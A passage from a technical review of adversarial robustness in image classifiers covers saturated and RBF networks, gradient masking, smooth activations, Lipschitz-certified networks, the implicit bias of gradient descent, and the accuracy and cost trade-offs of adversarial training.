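With β = 1, the gradient of p with respect to μ has length 0.74 at a distance of 1, 0.0007 at a distance of 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at a distance of 5. In a shallow network, the logarithm in the loss cancels the exponential for the correct class, so training can still pull a distant μ towards the data. A hidden RBF unit passes p itself to the next layer, with no logarithm to cancel the exponential, which may be why deep RBF networks are so much harder to train.

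RBF units also generalise poorly, because even a modest transformation moves the image away from the stored point. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried various models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition (a drop in output with squared distance) to resist the attack had high training error when trained with stochastic gradient descent. This is the most direct evidence for the trade-off, but they report it in one sentence, without architectures or error rates. The high training error could mean that the optimiser failed or that the models could not fit the data.

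### Whether low confidence counts as robustness

Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. The usual definition of robustness is stricter. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) calls a classifier robust at an input if the label it assigns stays the same for every change within the budget. By this definition, a network that mislabels more than half of the attacked digits is not robust, however low its confidence.

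Low confidence in mistakes is still useful if a system can decline to answer. The network's mistakes have an average confidence of 1.2%, so at most 2.4% of them can reach 50% confidence. A system that rejected every image below that threshold would therefore accept wrong answers on no more than 1.3% of the attacked digits. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples made far fewer mistakes, but made them with high confidence.

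The system would probably reject many clean digits too, because its average confidence on them is only 60.6%. An attacker can also make it reject an image that it would otherwise have read correctly. Such rejections are tolerable if a clerk reads the rejected images, but not if a car has to recognise a road sign at once. The RBF figures come from a single-step attack designed to cause errors, not to make the network confident in them, so a stronger attack might cause more errors and raise the network's confidence in them.

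### Networks that saturate on purpose

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to saturate. They took the idea from biological neurons, which add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly before switch-like responses take over. Their training loss penalises each unit's distance from the nearest region where its activation function is flat. A ReLU is flat below zero, so its penalty is its output. A sigmoid is never completely flat, so they penalised its slope instead.

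The table gives accuracy on MNIST, on clean images and then under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

| Network | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, fully connected | 97.6%, 0% | 92.3%, 81.7% | 97.0%, 94.4% |
| ReLU, fully connected | 98.1%, 0.4% | 92.3%, 91.0% | 95.2%, 94.6% |
| ReLU, convolutional | 99.4%, 5.6% | 99.3%, 83.8% | 99.3%, 98.5% |

The saturated networks resisted FGSM better than the networks trained on adversarial examples, even though their own training included none. They were awkward to train, as the 2014 claim predicts. Nayebi and Ganguli had to start the penalty at zero and increase it gradually. They found a workable schedule more easily for the convolutional network than for the fully connected ones.

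They also tried iterative attacks, which in several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, failed even after 30 million gradient steps. The attack as they describe it had no limit on the size of the change, and the network recognised real 7s, so images that would have succeeded certainly existed. The failure shows only that the gradients did not lead to them.

A month later, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explained why in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks and found that, in the sigmoid version, more than 98% of the input gradient's entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

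The zeros come from rounding. If a sigmoid unit's input is 20, its output differs from 1 by about two billionths. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this output to exactly 1, so the computed slope, output × (1 − output), becomes zero. Dividing the input by four gives an output of 0.993, which is still nearly saturated, but raises the slope to a usable 0.0066. Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep in this way to compute the gradient, then tested the resulting images on the original network. For the ReLU network, where the softmax had saturated, they scaled down the last layer's activations instead.

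| Saturated network | No attack | Plain FGSM | FGSM with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

This is the simplest form of gradient masking. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had described a similar failure in distilled networks, where training makes the inputs to the softmax so large that almost all the gradients FGSM gets are zero at first. Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not show that the same attack would fool the original networks. But their own networks had similar distributions of weights and activations, and anyone who claims the original networks are robust now has to prove it.

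Nayebi and Ganguli gave a second explanation, which applies even to a linear classifier. Saturated networks have many weights near zero and a few very large ones. For a given L2 norm, such weights have a smaller L1 norm, so a sign step changes the output less. In simulations with random weights, this increased the perturbation size an attacker needs, measured relative to the average size of the input values, by almost 40%. Brendel and Bethge's networks also had many near-zero weights and a few large ones, but they still failed on most images.

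### The conflict at initialisation

Trainability and robustness may conflict from the start of training. The usual initial weights, of size 1/√d for a unit with d inputs, preserve the signal but let the damage from an attack grow with image size. Weights of about 1/d would stop this growth for a single unit but weaken the signal. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, they would weaken it about 32-fold, and ten such layers would weaken it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Hardly any information about the image would reach the output, and hardly any training gradient would reach the early layers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the usual scaling is incompatible with small input gradients, and that simply reducing it would make deep networks impossible to train.

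They add a caveat that considerably weakens this conflict. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the network's decisions, just as it does not change those of a single linear unit. Halving every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network with no biases divides each logit by 1,024, but the largest logit is still the largest, so exactly the same perturbations fool the network. The cross-entropy does change, and so does the damage when it is measured as a rise in loss. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes more generally that any function with a finite Lipschitz constant is a rescaled version of one whose constant is 1.

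The conflict therefore shows only that a network cannot become robust just by starting smaller, not that a trainable network must be easy to fool.

### Smoother activation functions

Smoothing the kink in the ReLU provides evidence against a strict trade-off. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues suspected that the kink is especially harmful in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to build the perturbations and to update the weights.

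One experiment tested the activation function's roles in computing outputs and in backpropagation separately. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet computed its outputs with ReLU but backpropagated using the slope of a smooth approximation, Parametric Softplus. It was trained on single-step attacks with random starts and tested against 200-step PGD, both at ε = 4/255.

| Where backpropagation used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
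|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Building perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the smooth slope for the weight updates also lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. Training twice as long with plain ReLU lowered the loss to 2.62 but reduced robustness by 1.8 points. Better gradients therefore helped the network both fit the data and resist attack.

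Replacing the ReLU altogether helped more. With SiLU, which multiplies a unit's input by its sigmoid, clean accuracy was 69.7% and accuracy under PGD was 42.3%. Unlike the ReLU, SiLU also responds to negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs. It reached 40.3% under PGD, which suggests that smoothness accounts for most of the gain. They also tested ELU, which has a kink at zero unless its parameter equals 1. Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 reduced robustness by 7.9 points, but by only 0.5 points in a version that stays smooth.

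The benefit is less consistent on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that three smooth functions improved accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 2.3 points, but ELU and SiLU did worse than ReLU and had higher training error. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that SiLU gave the most reliable gains, though only about one point, and that the ranking of the other functions changed with the amount of training data. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that ReLU usually performed best under basic adversarial training and SiLU under more advanced methods.

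*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, March 2026) varied the sharpness of the bend directly, measuring it by the activation function's largest second derivative. This value is 0.5 for SiLU, 2.5 for the Parametric Softplus used on ImageNet, and unbounded for ReLU. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 peaked when the value was between 4 and 10. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy below 4 to networks too close to linear to fit the task, and the lower accuracy above 10 to a loss that curves too sharply as the weights change.

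They trained each setting only once, and their optimum doesn't match the ImageNet results, where SiLU beat Parametric Softplus by 3.6 points even though SiLU bends more gently. Still, the decline at high curvature is hard to reconcile with the hope that more nonlinear units would be more robust. These experiments show that trainability and robustness can improve together, but they don't test the strongly nonlinear models that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind, because a smooth bend makes a network more linear over short distances than a kink does.

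### Networks with a guaranteed limit on their slope

Lipschitz-constrained networks control the slope directly. Suppose that the vector of logits never moves more than L times as far as the input, in L2 norm. A perturbation of length r can then change the gap between two logits by at most √2 Lr, so the label cannot change as long as

r < lead / (√2 L)

where the lead is the gap between the two highest logits. This gives a guarantee for each image from a single run of the network, with no attack. Brau and colleagues illustrate why L matters with a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2. The lead vanished within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 guaranteed its answer up to 0.24.

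GloRo, a 2021 method, uses the same formula to decide when to decline an answer. It adds an "abstain" class that scores √2 Lε above the runner-up, so the network answers only when no perturbation within the budget could change its answer. The RBF network's low confidence provides no such guarantee.

To keep L at 1, designers build every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. Orthogonal matrices are ideal because they preserve the length of every vector. Backpropagation multiplies by the transposed matrix, which is also orthogonal, so the training gradient keeps its length too. ReLUs would still weaken the gradient by blocking negative inputs, so many designs instead sort groups of values or take the absolute value, whose slope is always +1 or −1. Unlike networks with saturated units, these networks limit the slope of the logits without shrinking the gradient that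 trains the weights.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that earlier models of this kind often underfitted even CIFAR-100, and that most had no more than 32 million parameters. Keeping their weight matrices orthogonal also took a lot of computation. An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality, so LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation computed from the gradient. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some of the features to neighbouring positions, which preserves lengths too.

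LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. The table compares it on ImageNet with LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network is guaranteed to classify correctly under any perturbation within the stated L2 radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255, clean | Radius 36/255, certified | Radius 1, clean | Radius 1, certified |
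|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 classes. A deep network with a strict limit on its slope is therefore trainable, but it still fits ImageNet less well than the ResNet-50 with smooth activations, which had 69.7% clean accuracy. Part of the gap depends on the loss. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) shows that adjusting the temperature in the cross-entropy trades accuracy against robustness in a Lipschitz network.

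These guarantees cover FGSM only at budgets smaller than the usual ones. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 radius of 36/255 covers max-norm changes of up to 0.09 brightness levels, and a radius of 1 covers up to 0.66 levels. The networks may withstand larger max-norm attacks, but Hu and colleagues report only L2 certificates.

A certificate can also be wrong if the program computes it inaccurately. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo's reference implementation, which certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58 even though attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. One common source of error is an iterative method that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the guaranteed radius is too large. LipNeXt avoids that method but trains in low precision and approximates its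 rotations, so its guarantees depend on the numerical accuracy of the whole calculation.

Transformers are even harder to constrain. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so the slope has no upper limit. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified attention and limited the weight matrices throughout training. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, their 145-million-parameter language model predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give any practical guarantee.

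That number greatly overstates how sensitive the model is on real text, because it multiplies together the worst cases of all the layers. On one batch, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The constrained models also trained without layer normalisation and other standard stabilising measures. Limiting the weights therefore made it easier to keep training stable, although the strictest limit badly hurt accuracy.

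Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10. Two networks, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, both had about 45% clean accuracy, but the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attack's L2 budget grew. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

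## Whether gradient descent favours fragile networks, and what robust training costs

Designers of Lipschitz networks build robustness into the architecture. For an ordinary network, robustness depends on whether the architecture can represent a robust classifier, whether ordinary training finds it, and whether adversarial training can find it with acceptable trade-offs. The tension Goodfellow and colleagues described between easy training and robustness concerns the last two questions. Theorists have since proved that, for some kinds of data, a robust network exists but ordinary training still leads to a fragile one.

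### A robust network that training passes over

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each training image has n input values and an L2 norm of √n, so its root-mean-square value is 1. The images are nearly perpendicular to one another, as images of random static are when n is large.

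Their simplest example has n images, half in each class. Each image has the value √n at its own position and zero everywhere else. Two networks classify all of the images correctly, outputting +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Both networks have one hidden unit per image, and the output weight of the unit for image xⱼ is that image's label.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
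| Weights into unit j | 2xⱼ/n | xⱼ/n |
| Bias of unit j | −1 | 0 |
| Sum entering the ReLU, own image | 1 | 1 |
| Sum entering the ReLU, any other image | −1 | 0 |
| L2 change that flips the answer | at least √n/2 | 2√2 |

For n = 3,072, the last row gives 27.7 and 2.8. In the robust network, each image is far from switching on any unit but its own, while in the fragile network every other unit is exactly at its threshold. An attacker can switch on all n/2 units of the opposite class by adding 4/√n at each of their positions. Each unit then contributes only 4/n, but these small effects add up, as in the linear explanation, and move the output by 2, from +1 to −1.

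Training prefers the fragile network because of what happens after it has classified every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering it by enlarging the outputs, and the weights grow without limit. Only their direction settles. Earlier theorems, which Vardi and colleagues build on, show that for networks of this kind the direction satisfies the first-order conditions of the following problem, at least when the training steps are infinitely small:

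minimise ½‖θ‖₂², subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, f is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Training therefore tends towards networks that reach the required outputs with small weights. Theorists call this preference an implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss.

The robust network has a much larger ‖θ‖₂² than the fragile one. An image has length √n, so very small weights can produce an output of 1, but the robust network's bias of −1 has magnitude 1 regardless of n. A unit's output weight can be scaled down, and its incoming weights and bias scaled up by the same factor, without changing the network's function. With the scaling that minimises ‖θ‖₂², each unit adds about 2 to it in the robust network and 2/√n in the fragile one. For n = 3,072, these contributions are 2 and 0.036, which differ by a factor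 of about 55.

The general theorem covers every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width. A single perturbation fools the network on all m training images if the attacker subtracts it from images in one class and adds it to images in the other. The perturbation points along the sum of yᵢxᵢ, and its length is at most a constant times √(n/m). If m grows in proportion to n, this bound stays constant, while the robust network withstands perturbations whose length grows like √n. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it would also fool any other network that training might produce from the same data.

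The theorem holds only for a limited number of training images, roughly √n if they are random. That is about 55 for n = 3,072, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. To test larger training sets, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to n^1.5 random images, with n between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √n still fooled each network on at least 92% of its training images. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is far lower than in normal practice.

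### Clusters and new images

Fragility matters more on new images than on training images. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new images and much larger training sets. Its data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √n and are nearly perpendicular, and every image is a centre plus Gaussian noise.

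Somewhat more than k training images are enough for the trained network to classify almost all new images correctly, even if it has far more weights than there are training images. But if both classes have a substantial share of the clusters, a perturbation of length about √(n/k) changes the network's answer on almost all new images. A network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands any perturbation of length up to √n/8.

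Frei and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by n. This classifier labels the data correctly, but it responds to all k cluster directions. Its gradient has length about √(k/n), so an attacker needs to move an image only about √(n/k). The trained ReLU network isn't linear, but they prove that it also responds to all k directions. Near any image, the robust network responds to only one cluster's direction.

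This supports part of the 2014 argument, since ordinary training finds a solution that is sensitive in the same way as a linear one. It also shows that the fragility is avoidable for these data. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is accurate on new images and withstands changes proportional to √n, so the training set contains enough information to build a robust classifier.

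### Labels, activations and time

Both theorems describe the result of training for an infinite time. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps from very small initial weights. They prove that each hidden unit ends up pointing along the average of all the cluster centres in its class, which makes the network fragile. The proof requires n to be at least proportional to k¹⁰, or about ten billion input values for ten clusters if the constant is 1. In a simulation with ten clusters and n = 3,072, the units averaged the cluster centres in the same way.

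Training the network on more detailed labels, which give the cluster instead of the class, changes the result. Gradient descent then gives each cluster its own units, and adding up the cluster probabilities for each class yields a two-class network whose robustness is optimal up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that predicts the clusters with almost no loss, so the labels alone do not guarantee robustness. It also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which here favours the robust solution.

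They tested the idea on a ResNet-18 by merging the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained on the ten original classes were more robust at the two-class task than networks trained on the two merged classes. But finer labels alone don't make a network robust, since the ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked had learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes and was only 0.2% accurate under attack at 4/255.

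A different activation function can also reverse the bias. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, raise the ReLU's output to a power p and divide by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by

cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights

Suppose each class has 50 clusters with perpendicular centres. The cosine between one centre and the average direction of its class is 1/√50, or 0.14. With p = 3, a unit pointing along the average therefore loses 98% of its output, while a unit pointing at a single centre loses nothing. This difference now pushes training towards giving each cluster its own unit.

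If the cluster centres have length 1 and there is little noise, a network that averages K clusters fails at an L2 distance of about 1/√K, which is 0.1 for K = 100. A network with separate units withstands changes up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. In 2024 it was still partly a conjecture that training finds these two networks. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that training a polynomial ReLU network without adversarial examples finds an optimally robust classifier when the data are Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres.

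Trainability still limits how large p can be. Min and Vidal note that a very large p reduces almost every unit's output and gradient to zero, which stalls training. RBF units have the same problem.

Even when gradient descent heads for the most robust boundary, it may take a long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two ReLU units and a single input value. It has two training points, −1 and +1, so the best boundary is at 0. If the units have weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, the network's boundary ends up at

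(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights. The denominator grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. If the constant is 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, the boundary comes within 0.1 of the best position after roughly 10⁵ steps, but within 0.01 only after more than 10⁴⁰. A boundary that is 0.1 off centre still leaves 90% of the best possible margin, so the slow convergence reduces robustness only slightly in this example. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect the same slow dynamics in large networks but have not proved it.

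These results also depend on the optimiser. They assume gradient descent, usually with infinitely small steps, while many engineers use methods such as Adam that scale each weight's step separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin analysis to Adam and another optimiser, Muon. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that robustness guarantees derived for infinitely small steps may not carry over to methods such as Adam.

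The evidence for photographs is indirect, because nobody knows whether classes of photographs resemble well-separated clusters, and the theorems cover only shallow networks. The theorems do show that a trained network can be fragile even when neither the task nor the architecture is at fault.

### Why adversarial training is harder to optimise

Adversarial training changes the objective instead of relying on implicit bias:

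minimise over θ the average of: the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ

In adversarial training, the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so each update changes the examples that the network has to learn, whereas in ordinary training the images stay the same. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this dependence can make the weight gradient change abruptly.

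Their illustration has one weight, θ, one input, x = 1, and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attack, training makes θ negative and the loss falls smoothly. An attacker who may change x by up to ε chooses 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when it is negative. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss therefore jumps:

- With ε = 0.6, the slope is 0.2 just below zero and 0.8 just above it. Training still makes θ negative, but more slowly.
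- With ε = 1.2, the slope is −0.1 just below zero and 1.1 just above it. The loss rises in both directions, so the best weight is 0 and the classifier ignores its input.

For linear classifiers with several classes, Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget always has this second effect, and the best model gives every image the same answer. For networks with a smooth loss, they bound the change in the weight gradient between two settings of the weights:

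change in gradient ≤ A × (distance between the weights) + 2εB

A measures how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and B measures how fast it changes with the input. In ordinary training ε is zero, so the second term vanishes and nearby weights have nearly the same gradient. In adversarial training the second term remains no matter how close the weights are, because the worst perturbation can switch from one part of the allowed region to another.

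In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger perturbation budgets made it harder for networks to leave the poor region around their initial weights, and some networks ended up predicting the same class for every input. Late in training, the gradients stayed large and the minima were sharper, so the loss rose faster when the weights moved. Although the loss was rougher as a function of the weights, adversarial training makes it flatter and more linear as a function of the input.

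As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose starting with a small ε, increasing it gradually and then repeating the cycle. They report better robustness than with a fixed ε, less sensitivity to the learning rate and no extra computation. Nayebi and Ganguli also had to introduce their saturation penalty gradually, so a slow start seems to help with more than one kind of robust training.

### Robustness that declines late in training

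Adversarial training can also go on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on PGD examples and measured accuracy under PGD throughout. On CIFAR-10, robustness on test images improved sharply when they first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100. Soon afterwards it began to decline while the loss on adversarial training images kept falling, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

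The table gives accuracy under PGD at its best point and at the end of training. SVHN is the dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Images | Max-norm budget | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The decline is smaller for L2 attacks on the three sets of small images, but accuracy on ImageNet falls from 37.0% to 5.2%. The best figures are slightly optimistic because they are the highest accuracies on the test images themselves.

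Robust overfitting is more gradual than catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving after the network has fitted the training set. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline in robustness smoother, but also reduced the best robustness reached during training. Larger networks did better overall but still overfitted.

Early stopping was hard to improve on. TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a separate penalty for robustness, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under attack on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy under attack fell to 49.4%. Weight penalties and the usual ways of altering training images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did better,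 though the results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

These experiments suggest that optimisation is only part of the difficulty. A network can keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues showed this with a dataset in which one strong input is right for 95% of the images and many weak inputs together identify the class almost perfectly.

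An attacker can make the weak inputs look exactly like those of the other class by shifting each one slightly, but a shift of that size leaves the strong input almost intact.

The strong and weak inputs disagree on 5 of every 100 clean images, where the weak inputs are right, and on 95 of every 100 attacked images, where the strong input is right. On the other 5 attacked images, both kinds of input point to the wrong class. The classifier can't tell whether a disagreement comes from a clean image or an attacked one. If it follows the weak inputs in a share q of all disagreements, it gets 95 + 5q clean images right, but only 95(1 − q) attacked ones.

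| Share q | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do better on these data, so more training images or a better optimiser would not help.

Adversarial training pushes a network towards the top row. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests a mechanism in toy networks trained to reproduce their input features. Every brittle feature that the attack flips adds to the training loss, and these features also interfere more with others stored in the same units. Dropping them lowers the loss under attack but also loses the information they carried about clean inputs.

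How far this applies to photographs depends on how accurate the best robust features are. If the strong input were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier using it alone would lose at most a tenth of a percentage point of clean accuracy. The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a person still labels it correctly. If people can do so for nearly every altered image, robust features must be enough for nearly perfect accuracy, and the data don't make most of the present gap unavoidable.

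The clustered data of Frei and colleagues have no trade-off between robustness and accuracy, since the robust network is also accurate. Fragility there comes from training, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues it comes from the data. Both causes could apply to real images.

### Accuracy and cost in 2026

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark by Pan and Yao shows the trade-offs of robust training using only ResNet-18 networks and no extra data. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255. GAT and NuAT are fast methods that add penalties to the loss.

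| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% | 48 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The most robust of these networks is about 13 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, and an attacker can still fool it on about half of all images. Pan and Yao see a fundamental tension in their results. On CIFAR-100, SSAT, another fast method, had 66.8% accuracy on clean images but only 18.8% under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, it had 59.8% on clean images and 11.9% under AutoAttack.

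However, better training can improve either clean or robust accuracy without reducing the other, at least at the levels that a ResNet-18 reaches. GAT has nearly the same clean accuracy as PGD training, but its robust accuracy is almost five percentage points higher and it takes less than half the time. Plain FGSM training has lower clean and robust accuracy than the other four methods.

Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even though the usual perturbation budget is half as large. At 4/255, the network of Xie and colleagues reached about 42%, and that of Qin and colleagues reached about 47%.

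Larger networks and more data narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a large enough network can reduce its error on adversarial training images almost to zero, and that more training data brings its error on new images closer to that level. For such networks, the main obstacle becomes extending a robust fit to new images, rather than representing or learning one on the training set.

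The leading entries on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust classifiers, follow this approach. Many use much larger networks than a ResNet-18, and they increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Pan and Yao warn that such synthetic sets can blur the boundary between training and test data, which may make a network look more robust than it is. Synthetic sets also make it hard to tell whether a better score comes from the training method, the network or the data.

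RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, a third gradient attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack with 5,000 queries. This accuracy is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness. Melamed and colleagues found further adversarial examples for several leading models by choosing better target classes.
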